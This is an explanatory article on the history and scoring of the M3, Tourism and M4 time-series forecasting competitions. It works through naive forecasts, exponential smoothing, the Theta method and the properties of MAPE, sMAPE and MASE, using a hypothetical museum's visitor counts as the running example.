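# The M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting benchmarks: history, scoring and later use

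## What a forecasting competition measures

M3, Tourism and M4 are public collections of time series on which researchers compare forecasting methods. A time series is a sequence of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as a country's quarterly output or the monthly arrivals at an airport. The smallest collection holds 1,311 series and the largest 100,000. Each was used in a competition in which the organisers released the early part of every series, withheld the last few values, and scored each method by how close its forecasts came to those values. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) still uses all three as test data, along with the 1982 collection on which they were modelled.

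### One series from start to finish

A hypothetical museum has counted its visitors, in thousands, every month for three years and three months, so the frequency of the series is monthly. The series also has seasonality, a pattern that repeats each year, with busy summers and very quiet Januaries. Forecasters describe seasonality by the number of observations in one cycle, which is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly data and 1 (meaning no seasonality) for yearly data.

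An organiser gives forecasters the first 36 months of the series, the training part, and withholds the last three, January to March, as the test part. December, the last month the forecasters know, is the forecast origin, and the three months after it are the horizon. Real competitions use longer horizons. In M3 and M4, the horizon for a monthly series is 18 months, and every forecast is made from the same origin.

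The simplest method is the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. December brought 72 thousand visitors, so the forecast is 72 thousand for each month. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, which gives 55, 66 and 88 thousand. This captures the seasonal pattern but misses any growth since then.

A third forecast, Naive2, fixes this by removing the seasonality first and putting it back afterwards. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (1982), Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues estimated the seasonality by comparing each value with a moving average centred on it. Suppose this method gives the museum's usual ratios to an average month as 0.6 for December, 0.5 for January, 0.6 for February and 0.8 for March. Dividing December's 72 by 0.6 gives an underlying level of 120. Naive2 multiplies that level by each later month's ratio,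 which gives forecasts of 60 for January, 72 for February and 96 for March.

| | January | February | March | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual visitors | 64 | 75 | 100 | |
| Naive | 72 | 72 | 72 | 14.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 55 | 66 | 88 | 12.7% |
| Naive2 | 60 | 72 | 96 | 4.8% |

The last column is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Naive2 is off by 4 out of 64, then 3 out of 75, then 4 out of 100, which averages about 4.8%. Errors need some scaling because the next series may be steel output in tonnes, and a raw average would mostly reflect the series with the biggest numbers. If Naive2 has a MAPE of 15.2% on the steel series, its score over the two series is 10%. A competition repeats this for every series and every method, then ranks the methods.

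Organisers can also average the results in more than one way. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, pool all series and horizons at once, and warn that other ways of averaging can lead to different conclusions. In a pooled average, a monthly series with 18 forecasts has three times the weight of a yearly series with six. They add that published competition results do not always make clear which calculation the organisers used.

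### The standard methods

Naive forecasts serve mainly as a baseline for judging other forecasts, and beating them is harder than it sounds. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts did no better than repeating the last value.

Exponential smoothing is the next step up. Robert Brown developed it after the Second World War to predict demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, at a time when the arithmetic had to suit mechanical calculators. The simple version keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

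$F_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1 - \alpha) F_t$

Here $y_t$ is the latest value, $F_t$ is the method's earlier forecast of it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software sets to minimise past errors. If the museum's seasonally adjusted December value is 120, the forecast for it was 110 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new level is 113. January's forecast is half of that, 56.5. A larger $\alpha$ makes the forecast react faster to changes but also more strongly to noise. Holt's version adds a trend, and the Holt-Winters version adds seasonality as well.

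ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the series with its changes from one period to the next. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularized them in a 1970 book, and older papers often call the approach "Box-Jenkins". The original approach needs an analyst to transform the data, choose and estimate a model, examine the variation it leaves unexplained, and repeat these steps if necessary.

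Forecast combination means averaging the forecasts of several methods. If Naive2 predicts 60 for January and exponential smoothing 56.5, the combined forecast is 58.25.

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA are normally local methods, which estimate the parameters for each series from that series alone. A global method estimates one set of parameters from many series together. As *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) points out, a global model can still treat the forecasts for different series as independent, even though the series share parameters. Global models are attractive because they stay the same size however many series there are, whereas a thousand local models need a thousand sets of parameters. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) uses this difference to derive error bounds, under which a global model can be quite complex and still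 generalise better than local ones on a large dataset.

It is less clear whether M3 and M4 are suitable for testing global models. In *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) consider the two collections of limited use for this purpose because most of their series are unrelated, and a global model should do best on related series, such as the sales of one shop. However, *Principles and Algorithms* cites recent evidence that global methods also give surprisingly good results on mixed groups of series.

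### Two ways to count the length of a series

Sources give different lengths for the same series because some count only the training part and others count both the training and test parts. For M3, Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* gives a range of 14 to 126 observations, whereas Godahewa and colleagues give 20 to 144. Both are correct, since the shortest series are yearly, with 14 values for training and 6 for testing, and the longest are monthly, with 126 for training and 18 for testing.

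Series lengths that include the test values are not comparable with lengths that exclude them. The M3 organisers' description, which OpenML (2024) reproduces beside its copy of the yearly data, gives the yearly series a median length of 19. This median is below the Monash archive's minimum of 20 because the organisers left out the six test values, which the archive includes.

Reported series lengths in the other collections also depend on whether the test part is counted. For M4's hourly series, *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024) gives a minimum of 700 observations and the Monash archive gives 748, a difference equal to the 48-hour horizon. The shortest monthly Tourism series has 67 months for training, according to *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasts with Autoregressive Transformation Models* (2021), and so 91 months with its 24-month test part. OpenML's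 file joins both parts, so anyone who wants a score comparable with the original competition has to remove the last six values before training, because those are the values the model will be tested on.

### How the competitions began

Comparing forecasting methods on hundreds of real series now seems obvious, but in the 1970s many statisticians thought it misguided. They believed, roughly, that each series follows some true model, that the forecaster's job is to identify it, and that a table of average errors reflects the person running the methods more than the methods themselves.

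According to Hyndman, the earliest serious comparison was probably in David Reid's PhD at the University of Nottingham in 1969. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger built on it in 1974 with a study of 106 series, which they presented to the Royal Statistical Society. One of their results was that combining forecasts improves accuracy. A discussant replied that a combined method was "in danger of falling between two stools". Maurice Priestley objected more convincingly that combining can help only if the Box-Jenkins model is inadequate, since an adequate model would already give the optimal forecast. That holds only if the series really follows a model the analyst can find, an idea Hyndman considers absurd for real data.

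Five years later Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented results for more methods on a new set of 111 series to the same society. *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) aimed to give planners some objective basis for choosing a method. The audience was upset that ARIMA models did worse than many simple ones. Chris Chatfield suspected that the analysts were at fault, calling them "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis and Hibon replied that he might read some of the psychological literature on bias.

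Chatfield's criticism was fair, because when one team runs every method, the results reflect the team's skill as well as the methods' accuracy. So for the next study, which became the first M competition, Makridakis recruited experts to run the methods they knew best. The competition took place in 1981 and the results appeared in 1982. Hyndman describes it as open to anyone, but Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) recall in *The future of forecasting competitions* that there were seven participants, all of whom Makridakis knew and invited by telephone or post. Their account is probably more reliable, since Makridakis organised the competition.

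The collection had grown to 1,001 series: 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly, with horizons of 6, 8 and 18 periods respectively. The organisers filled quotas for different types of data rather than sampling at random, so the averages describe this collection, not time series in general. They compared 24 methods. Box-Jenkins took its analyst more than an hour per series. The organisers let the experts responsible for Box-Jenkins and two other methods forecast only 111 series, every ninth one on the list. They also excluded from the averages a few series whose MAPE exceeded 1,000%.

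Makridakis and Hibon later condensed the results into four findings:

1. Statistically sophisticated or complex methods do not necessarily forecast more accurately than simple ones.
2. The ranking of the methods changes with the error measure.
3. A combination of methods is more accurate, on average, than the methods that go into it.
4. The accuracy of a method depends on the length of the horizon.

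By MAPE, the best method overall was simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. Even when a specialist applied Box-Jenkins, its average rank was 0.09 of a place behind that of simple smoothing, less than the 0.36 needed for a significant difference. This refutes the claim that ARIMA must win if properly applied, but it does not show that ARIMA is worse. Makridakis and colleagues report in their 2020 survey that better algorithms for choosing the model have since made ARIMA competitive. They suggest that simple methods succeed because a complex model can fit noise in the training data and loses more accuracy when the pattern changes after the forecast origin.

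A method's rank can depend on the type of series. Holt's method, which includes a trend, ranked about one place better than simple smoothing on yearly series and 0.15 of a place worse on monthly ones. Both differences were significant, but they disappeared over all 1,001 series. Makridakis and colleagues concluded in 1982 that users should pick a method to suit their data. They also found that the choice of series accounted for far more of the significant variation in the errors than the horizon did, and that the horizon accounted for more than the choice of method. The test behind this result assumes normally distributed errors, which they admit is false here, but the result is a useful warning that a single overall ranking leaves out differences between series.

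Hyndman credits the 1982 paper with turning researchers' attention to automatic methods, the dangers of overfitting, and the question of which models forecast well. In *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, Fildes and Makridakis (1995) compared two decades of accuracy studies with what accepted statistical thinking would predict, and still found anomalies they could not easily explain.

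### The three datasets

M3, Tourism and M4 keep the basic procedure of 1982 but move away from MAPE as the main measure. M3's symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Tourism added the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. M4 combines both measures in its overall weighted average (OWA), which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive2 and averages the two ratios.

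| Dataset | Year | Series | Frequencies | Main error measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | Yearly, quarterly, monthly, other | sMAPE |
| Tourism | 2011 | 1,311 | Yearly, quarterly, monthly | MASE |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | Yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily, hourly | OWA |

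## The M3 competition, 1998 to 2000

In 1998 Makridakis and Hibon ran a new competition on 3,003 series, three times as many as in 1982. They wanted to test whether the four findings of the first M competition would hold on a larger collection, and to attract more participants, especially researchers working on neural networks and on expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's rules for building a model. They called M3 "a final attempt by the authors to settle the accuracy issue", but Makridakis later organised M4. Hyndman, who quotes the phrase, calls it a brave thing for any academic to write.

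The M3 competition addressed a long-running dispute over whether simple methods forecast as well as complex ones. It used thousands of series and had specialists run their own methods, which made it harder for critics to blame the results on the choice of series or, as Chatfield had earlier, on the analysts' skill. In *The M3-competition* (2000), Makridakis and Hibon concluded that all four earlier findings still held.

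### The series

The International Institute of Forecasters, which distributes the data, gives this breakdown by frequency and subject. "Micro" series describe single firms or products, and "macro" series describe whole economies.

| Frequency | Horizon | Micro | Industry | Macro | Finance | Demographic | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 146 | 102 | 83 | 58 | 245 | 11 | 645 |
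| Quarterly | 8 | 204 | 83 | 336 | 76 | 57 | 0 | 756 |
| Monthly | 18 | 474 | 334 | 312 | 145 | 111 | 52 | 1,428 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 141 | 174 |
| Total | | 828 | 519 | 731 | 308 | 413 | 204 | 3,003 |

As in 1982, the organisers filled quotas, so the mix of series reflects their choices. The mix of subjects also differs a good deal by frequency. Macroeconomic series make up 44% of the quarterly data. Demographic series make up 38% of the yearly data but only 8% of the monthly data, so a method that does well on M3's yearly series may simply be good at forecasting demographic series.

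The organisers required at least 14 training observations for yearly series, 16 for quarterly, 48 for monthly and 60 for the rest, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. The average training part has about 22 observations for yearly series, 41 for quarterly and 99 for monthly, based on subtracting the forecast horizons from the full lengths listed in *N-BEATS* (2019), a paper on a neural network for forecasting. Njimi and Mélard note in *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series* that researchers who use ARIMA usually discard the yearly series because most are too short to model. Every value in the collection is positive, which makes percentage errors possible but is not typical of real data.

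Nobody outside the competition knows how much time separates the observations in the 174 series in the "other" row. The data package by Akram and Hyndman, *M3-Competition data*, labels their period "OTHER". Among later users, Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) treated these series as non-seasonal in *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space*, giving them a seasonal cycle of 1. Njimi and Mélard left them out because their software requires the interval, and worked with the remaining 2,829 series.

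### Methods and error measures

The published results cover 24 methods. The simpler ones include Naive2 and several kinds of exponential smoothing, including a damped version in which the trend gradually flattens out. Comb averaged the forecasts of simple, Holt and damped smoothing.

ARIMA forecasting had changed most since 1982, because software now chose the models and could apply them to the whole collection. One entry was called Box-Jenkins automatic. The commercial package Autobox had three separate submissions. Competitions normally forbid multiple submissions because they give one entrant several chances at a good score. An expert system called TSE-AX looked for outliers, transformed the data, chose an ARIMA model and checked its fit without human help. The entries also included two other commercial packages, ForecastPro and ForecastX. The Theta method, developed by Vassilis Assimakopoulos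 and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, was new. Despite the organisers' hopes, only one entry used neural networks.

The organisers scored all entrants on five measures. The museum's January forecasts show how the measures differ. The museum had 64 thousand visitors that month, while Naive2 predicted 60 thousand and simple exponential smoothing predicted 56.5 thousand.

- **sMAPE** compares Naive2's error of 4 with 62, the average of actual value and forecast, which gives 6.5%. For simple smoothing the error is 7.5 out of 60.25, or 12.4%. The score is the mean of these percentages.
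- **Median symmetric APE** takes the middle percentage instead of the mean, so a few enormous errors barely affect it.
- **Average ranking** places the methods in order on each forecast and averages their places. Naive2 would be first here and simple smoothing second.
- **Percentage better** counts how often one method has a smaller error than another.
- **Median RAE** (relative absolute error) divides a method's error by that of Naive2 on the same forecast, then takes the median. Simple smoothing gets 7.5 / 4, about 1.9, and anything above 1 is worse than Naive2.

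Makridakis and Hibon favoured sMAPE, and later papers nearly always quote it.

### Results

The table gives the published sMAPE for the leading entries, Box-Jenkins automatic and Naive2. The figures by frequency come from *N-BEATS*, which omits ForecastX.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 16.90 | 8.96 | 13.85 | 4.41 | 13.01 |
| ForecastPro | 17.14 | 9.77 | 13.86 | 4.60 | 13.19 |
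| ForecastX | – | – | – | – | 13.49 |
| Comb | 17.07 | 9.22 | 14.48 | 4.56 | 13.52 |
| Box-Jenkins automatic | 17.73 | 10.26 | 14.81 | 5.06 | 14.01 |
| Naive2 | 17.88 | 9.95 | 16.91 | 6.30 | 15.47 |

Theta's error was 16% lower than Naive2's overall, but only 5% lower on yearly series, where all the methods in the table were within one percentage point of each other. On quarterly series, Box-Jenkins automatic did worse than Naive2.

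The last column mostly reflects accuracy on the monthly series, which supply 69% of the forecasts. Theta and ForecastPro were practically tied on those series. About three quarters of Theta's overall lead comes from the quarterly series, which supply only 16% of the forecasts. The "other" series are easy to forecast, so leaving them out raises Theta's score from 13.01 to 13.35. That change is almost twice as large as Theta's lead over ForecastPro, so a score on the remaining 2,829 series isn't comparable with one on all 3,003.

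The subject of a series affects forecast error more than the choice of method does. Njimi and Mélard reran an improved TSE-AX after the competition and found that its average error one year ahead was 2.4% on yearly macroeconomic series, 12.3% on micro series and 17.2% on financial ones. For monthly micro series, the error was already about 25% one month ahead. These 474 series account for 23% of all M3 forecasts and, at that error rate, roughly two fifths of the overall sMAPE, so the M3 ranking depends heavily on how well methods forecast noisy company data.

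### How the Theta method works

The Theta method splits a series into two artificial series, forecasts each separately and averages the two forecasts. For example, suppose the museum's records cover only five months, August to December, with seasonally adjusted values of 102, 109, 111, 113 and 120.

1. **Remove the seasonality.** The method first tests whether a series is seasonal by checking how strongly its values correlate with those one full cycle earlier. In M3 this test picks out 555 of the 756 quarterly series and 780 of the 1,428 monthly ones. The method adjusts only these, dividing by seasonal ratios as Naive2 does.

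2. **Fit a straight line.** For the museum, the line of best fit runs through 103, 107, 111, 115 and 119, so it rises by 4 a month.

3. **Build the two theta lines.** A theta line keeps the trend of the data but multiplies every deviation from it by a number θ. If $A + Bt$ is the fitted line, then

$Z_t(\theta) = \theta Y_t + (1 - \theta)(A + Bt)$

Setting θ = 0 removes the deviations and leaves the straight line. Setting θ = 2 doubles them, so August's value moves from 1 below the line to 2 below, at 101. The average of the two theta lines is the original series.

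4. **Forecast each line.** The method extends the straight line to 123, 127 and 131. It applies simple exponential smoothing to the doubled line, which gives the same forecast for every month. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 101, that forecast is 115.4.

5. **Average the forecasts and restore the seasonality.** The averages are 119.2 for January, 121.2 for February and 123.2 for March. Multiplying by the museum's ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 gives 59.6, 72.7 and 98.6 thousand visitors.

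The averages rise by 2 a month, half the slope of the fitted line, because only one of the two forecasts has a slope. Hyndman and Billah showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* (working paper 2001, journal article 2003) that the method's forecasts are the same as those of simple exponential smoothing with drift. The drift is a fixed amount added to the level at every step, here half the fitted slope. The last row of this table shows the result of applying this simpler method directly to the museum's values.

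| | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonally adjusted value | 102 | 109 | 111 | 113 | 120 |
| Straight line (θ = 0) | 103 | 107 | 111 | 115 | 119 |
| Doubled line (θ = 2) | 101 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 121 |
| Smoothed level of the doubled line | 101.0 | 106.0 | 108.5 | 109.8 | 115.4 |
| Level of simple smoothing with drift | 102.0 | 106.5 | 109.8 | 112.4 | 117.2 |

In September, for example, the previous level of 102 plus the drift of 2 gives a forecast of 104. The actual value is 109, so α = 0.5 sets the new level halfway between the two, at 106.5. In every month, this level also equals the average of the straight line and the smoothed doubled line, which can be proved with a few lines of algebra.

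Write $L_t = A + Bt$ for the straight line and $S_t$ for the smoothed level of the doubled line $2Y_t - L_t$. Let $M_t$ be the average of $L_t$ and $S_t$. Simple exponential smoothing means that

$S_t = \alpha(2Y_t - L_t) + (1 - \alpha)S_{t-1}$

Putting this into the average gives

$M_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_t + S_t) = \alpha Y_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \alpha)(L_t + S_{t-1})$

The line rises by $B$ at each step, so $L_t + S_{t-1}$ equals $2M_{t-1} + B$, and therefore

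$M_t = \alpha Y_t + (1 - \alpha)\left(M_{t-1} + \tfrac{B}{2}\right)$

This is simple exponential smoothing with a drift of $B/2$. The Theta forecast $h$ steps ahead is the average of $L_n + hB$ and $S_n$, which equals $M_n + hB/2$, the same as the forecast with drift. For the museum's January, the forecast is 117.2 + 2 = 119.2.

Hyndman's code for the method, *R/theta.R*, takes another shortcut. It runs ordinary simple smoothing on the adjusted series and then adds

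$\tfrac{B}{2}\left(h - 1 + \frac{1 - (1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}\right)$

where $n$ is the number of observations. Simple smoothing lags behind a series that keeps rising, and the fraction makes up for the lag. In the example, ordinary smoothing that starts from the first value ends at 115.3, the correction for January is 3.9, and the sum is again 119.2.

Theta and smoothing with drift agree exactly if they use the same α and matching starting levels, but software that estimates these values separately can produce slightly different ones. This may be why *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) describes smoothing with drift as only an "approximation" of Theta. When Fiorucci and colleagues ran both versions on M3, the overall sMAPE was 13.05 for Theta and 13.08 for smoothing with drift.

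### Why halving the trend helps

The derivation doesn't explain why halving the slope should work well. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, call the halving arbitrary but treat it as an example of a sound general rule, to dampen trends. Economic series have frequent small shocks and occasional sudden breaks, so a forecast that extends the past trend at full strength will often overshoot. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, credits Dimitrios Thomakos and Nikolopoulos with a more formal explanation of Theta's success in M3. They analysed the method on series with a unit root, in which each shock shifts the level permanently.

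The mix of series in M3 probably helped as well. Fiorucci and colleagues used automatic model selection to sort the series and classed 1,633 of the 3,003 as trended. Projecting half a trend is a reasonable compromise for a method that treats all series alike when only about half of them have a trend.

They also let the software estimate the drift for each series instead of fixing it at half the slope. The overall sMAPE rose from 13.08 to 13.98, although the MASE improved slightly, from 1.16 to 1.14. They attribute the rise to sMAPE's heavy penalty on a few forecasts that were far too low. This suggests that fixing the drift mainly protects against occasional large errors.

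### Simple methods against complex ones

Makridakis and Hibon saw the results as further proof that complex methods do not necessarily beat simple ones. Comb, an average of three smoothing methods, beat Box-Jenkins automatic at every frequency. The three Autobox entries scored between 14.41 and 15.33, and the worst of them barely beat Naive2.

Hyndman objects that the two best methods did not look simple. ForecastPro's algorithm is secret, but its developers have revealed enough to show that it chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models for each series, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Box-Jenkins entry was ForecastPro restricted to ARIMA models, and allowing the wider choice cut the error from 14.01 to 13.19. The more elaborate procedure was clearly better in this case, though the improvement came from letting it use simpler models.

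Theta's original description ran to several pages of algebra, which Hyndman and Billah found "difficult to comprehend". *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) reports that forecasters at first regarded the method as quite complex. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) uses Theta as a standard benchmark and takes its "structural simplicity" for granted. The organisers' conclusion was right about the winner, but they could not have had the evidence for it in 2000.

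Later runs with open-source software allow a cleaner test, because one team applies every method to the same data. Fiorucci and colleagues report these results for all 3,003 series, with the computing time on a laptop:

| Method | sMAPE | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing, original data | 15.07 | 0.2 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 13.53 | 0.6 |
| Damped smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 13.24 | 1.5 |
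| Theta | 13.05 | 7.4 |
| Automatic choice of smoothing model | 13.28 | 38.4 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 14.27 | 23.5 |

Simple smoothing beats automatic ARIMA, but only after seasonal adjustment, which matters more here than the smoothing itself. Damped smoothing is as accurate as a program that searches through many smoothing models and takes about 25 times as long to run. These results support the organisers' case for simple methods, at least for short economic series scored by sMAPE.

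However, the ranking of methods can depend on whether errors are summarized by the mean or the median. In the reruns by Godahewa and colleagues, Theta has a lower mean sMAPE than ARIMA on the monthly series (13.86 against 14.24), but ARIMA has the lower median (9.01 against 9.25). ARIMA appears to do slightly better on a typical monthly series and to lose its advantage through a minority of large errors. This agrees with the second of the four findings, that rankings change with the error measure. It also means that "simple methods do as well" is as much about avoiding large errors as about accuracy on typical series.

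The finding on combinations is weaker. Damped smoothing, one of the three methods averaged in Comb, scored 13.24 alone in the rerun by Fiorucci and colleagues, better than the published 13.52 for Comb. The comparison is not exact because the software differs, but a better implementation of one method can evidently matter as much as averaging three. In *The M3 Competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) ran formal tests and again found no link between complexity and accuracy, but they also judged the claim about combinations unproven.

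M3 provides very little evidence about neural networks. The single entry did relatively poorly, but one entry cannot show whether the approach or the team's program was weak. Chatfield had made the same complaint about ARIMA in 1979. In 2006, Sven Crone organised a follow-up on 111 of the monthly series to attract more neural network entries.

The M3 results are also hard to replicate. Outsiders cannot rerun ForecastPro as it was in 1998, and even Theta is harder to reproduce than its simple formula suggests. Its inventors used the standard version, with θ = 0 and θ = 2, only on the monthly series and used other settings elsewhere. Fiorucci and colleagues nearly matched the published monthly score, with 13.83 against 13.85. On the quarterly series the standard version scored 9.23, no better than Comb, while the competition entry had scored 8.96. About a third of Theta's quarterly lead over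 ForecastPro therefore came from settings that the usual description of the method omits. Over all series the standard version was only slightly worse, at 13.05 against 13.01, partly because it did better than the original entry on yearly data.

Bergmeir and Hyndman's *M3Forecast* provides the forecasts from all the original methods in a free software package. Anyone can therefore score the 1998 entries again with a different error measure, including entries whose programs nobody can rerun.

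## How sMAPE scores a forecast, and why MASE was proposed

Hyndman rescored the M3 competition from its stored forecasts. His sMAPE figures did not match the published ones, and the order of the entries changed when he used other measures. The way each measure turns an error into a score helps explain why.

### From MAPE to sMAPE

For one actual value $y$ and one forecast $f$, the percentage error that goes into MAPE is

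$100\,\frac{|y - f|}{|y|}$

If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have an absolute percentage error of 10%. But a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100% unless it is negative, while one that is too high has no such limit. J. Scott Armstrong pointed out in 1985 that MAPE therefore favours low forecasts, and he and Collopy repeated the warning in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (1992).

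Suppose a museum expects either 50,000 or 150,000 visitors next month, with equal probability. A forecast of 100,000 has an expected percentage error of 67%, since it is off by 100% in one case and 33% in the other. The expected percentage error is 33% for a forecast of 50,000 and 100% for a forecast of 150,000. A forecaster trying to minimize MAPE would therefore predict 50,000, even though all three forecasts have the same expected absolute error of 50,000 visitors.

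In 1993 Makridakis described the problem in a slightly different way. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the percentage error is 33%. Swapping the two numbers raises it to 50%, although the gap is still 50. Symmetric MAPE removes this difference, since swapping the two numbers leaves its denominator unchanged:

$200\,\frac{|y - f|}{y + f}$

Both cases now score 40%. sMAPE also gives the same score, 66.7%, to a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it. A forecast of zero scores 200% for any positive actual value, and a positive forecast, however large, always scores less than that.

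### Several formulas with one name

Hyndman traced the history of the measure in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. Armstrong proposed the formula above in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE". Makridakis proposed almost the same measure in 1993 without crediting Armstrong, but he took the absolute value of the whole denominator, $|y + f|$. The M3 paper used Armstrong's version, again without crediting him. In 2004 Chen and Yang took the absolute value of each number separately, which makes the denominator $|y| + |f|$.

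If the data and the forecasts are all positive, the three formulas give the same score. They differ if a forecast is negative, as this table shows for an actual value of 100:

| Forecast | 110 | 90 | 0 | −50 | −150 | −300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 10 | 10 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Armstrong 1985 and the M3 paper | 9.52 | 10.53 | 200 | 600 | −1,000 | −400 |
| Makridakis 1993 | 9.52 | 10.53 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
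| Chen and Yang 2004, as a percentage | 9.52 | 10.53 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The M3 formula can therefore give a very bad forecast a negative score, which would improve the method's average. Its scores have no upper or lower limit, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, but Makridakis and Hibon stated that their version ran from −200 to 200, and Armstrong thought that his ran from 0 to 200. Only Chen and Yang gave the correct range for their formula, 0 to 2 (they did not multiply by 100).

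This matters for M3 because some entrants submitted negative forecasts, even though all the data were positive. The formula also varies between software packages. The permetrics library offers four variants, according to its documentation page, *SMAPE*. The page credits Armstrong with the version that has separate absolute values, which contradicts Hyndman's account. Benito Flores proposed a version in 1986 that is half of Armstrong's, so a score of 6.5 in one paper can be equivalent to 13 in another.

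### Why sMAPE is not symmetric

When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both wrong by 10, but sMAPE gives 110 a lower (better) score because a higher forecast increases the denominator. *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* (Goodwin and Lawton, 1999) showed that the difference becomes large when the errors are large. A forecast of 250 is wrong by 150 and scores 86%, whereas a forecast of 20 is wrong by 80 and scores 133%.

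They also proved that sMAPE can fall as the error grows, even among forecasts that are all too low. To see how, write the error as $e = y - f$, so that the forecast is $y - e$ and the average of the two numbers is $y - e/2$. In Makridakis's version, the score is then

$100\,\frac{|e|}{|y - e/2|}$

For a forecast that is too high, $e$ is negative, so the denominator grows with the size of the error and the score stays below 200. For a forecast that is too low, the denominator shrinks. It reaches zero when $e = 2y$, where the forecast is minus the actual value and the score is infinite. If the forecast is lower still, the denominator grows again and the score drops back towards 200. This is why −300 scores 400 in the table while −150, a better forecast, scores 1,000. Chen and Yang's version avoids this, but it gives every negative forecast a score of 200.

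Castle and colleagues measured how far a forecaster might shift a forecast to exploit these asymmetries. They simulated 100,000 short series that varied randomly around a fixed mean, with a standard deviation of 1, and looked for the amount that, when added to a naive forecast, gave the best average score.

| Mean of the series | Best shift for sMAPE | Best shift for MAPE | Best shift for MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
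| 10 | +0.09 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| 2 | +0.57 | −1.64 | −0.01 |

For sMAPE, the best shift is upward by roughly the variance divided by the mean, which is about 1% of the mean for the steadiest series here and 29% for the noisiest. So sMAPE replaces MAPE's bias toward low forecasts with a bias toward high ones, though on noisy data this bias is weaker than MAPE's. It also helps explain why smoothing with a freely estimated drift had a poor sMAPE on M3.

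The word "symmetric" in sMAPE's name still misleads people. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, wrongly states that overestimates and underestimates of the same size "produce identical error contributions" to sMAPE. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry wrong in 2006. He doesn't think the dispute is very useful, because the problem determines whether symmetry matters and on which scale.

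### Scaling by past errors

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) recommended against every measure that the organisers of the first M competition and M3 had used, and proposed a different kind. Their main objection was that the earlier measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. Their three examples were monthly returns on Disney shares, sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, and series N0472 from M3 itself.

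The share returns and the lubricant sales contain zeros, so percentage errors involve division by zero. N0472 sometimes has the same value twice in a row. A naive forecast then has zero error, so any measure that divides by the naive forecast's error on the same observation also involves division by zero. This affects M3's relative absolute error and the measure Armstrong and Collopy had recommended, a geometric mean of such ratios. Hyndman and Koehler also rejected rankings and "percentage better", because neither indicates how large the errors are.

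Their alternative, the mean absolute scaled error, still uses the naive forecast as a yardstick but measures its error over the whole training part:

$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{n+h} - f_{n+h}| \qquad\text{where}\qquad d = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=1}^{n-m} |y_{i+m} - y_i|$

Here $n$ is the number of training observations and $H$ is the horizon. The denominator, $d$, is the average change between each training value and the one $m$ periods earlier. When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to M3, they used $m = 1$, which compares each value with the one just before it. Later studies usually set $m$ to the length of the seasonal cycle, so for monthly data they compare each value with the one from the same month a year earlier.

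Suppose that in the museum's 36 months of training data, visitor numbers differed from those of the same month a year earlier by 8 thousand on average. The Naive2 forecasts for January to March were wrong by 4, 3 and 4 thousand, an average of 3.67 thousand, so their MASE is 3.67 / 8 = 0.46. The seasonal naive forecasts were wrong by 10 thousand on average, which gives a MASE of 1.25, and the plain naive forecasts by 13 thousand, which gives 1.63.

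The seasonal naive forecast does not score exactly 1, because MASE divides its errors on new data by its errors on past data. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), which uses MASE as its only error measure, makes this point to answer the worry that the measure is circular. In the museum's case, 1.25 means the latest three months were harder to predict from the previous year than earlier months had been.

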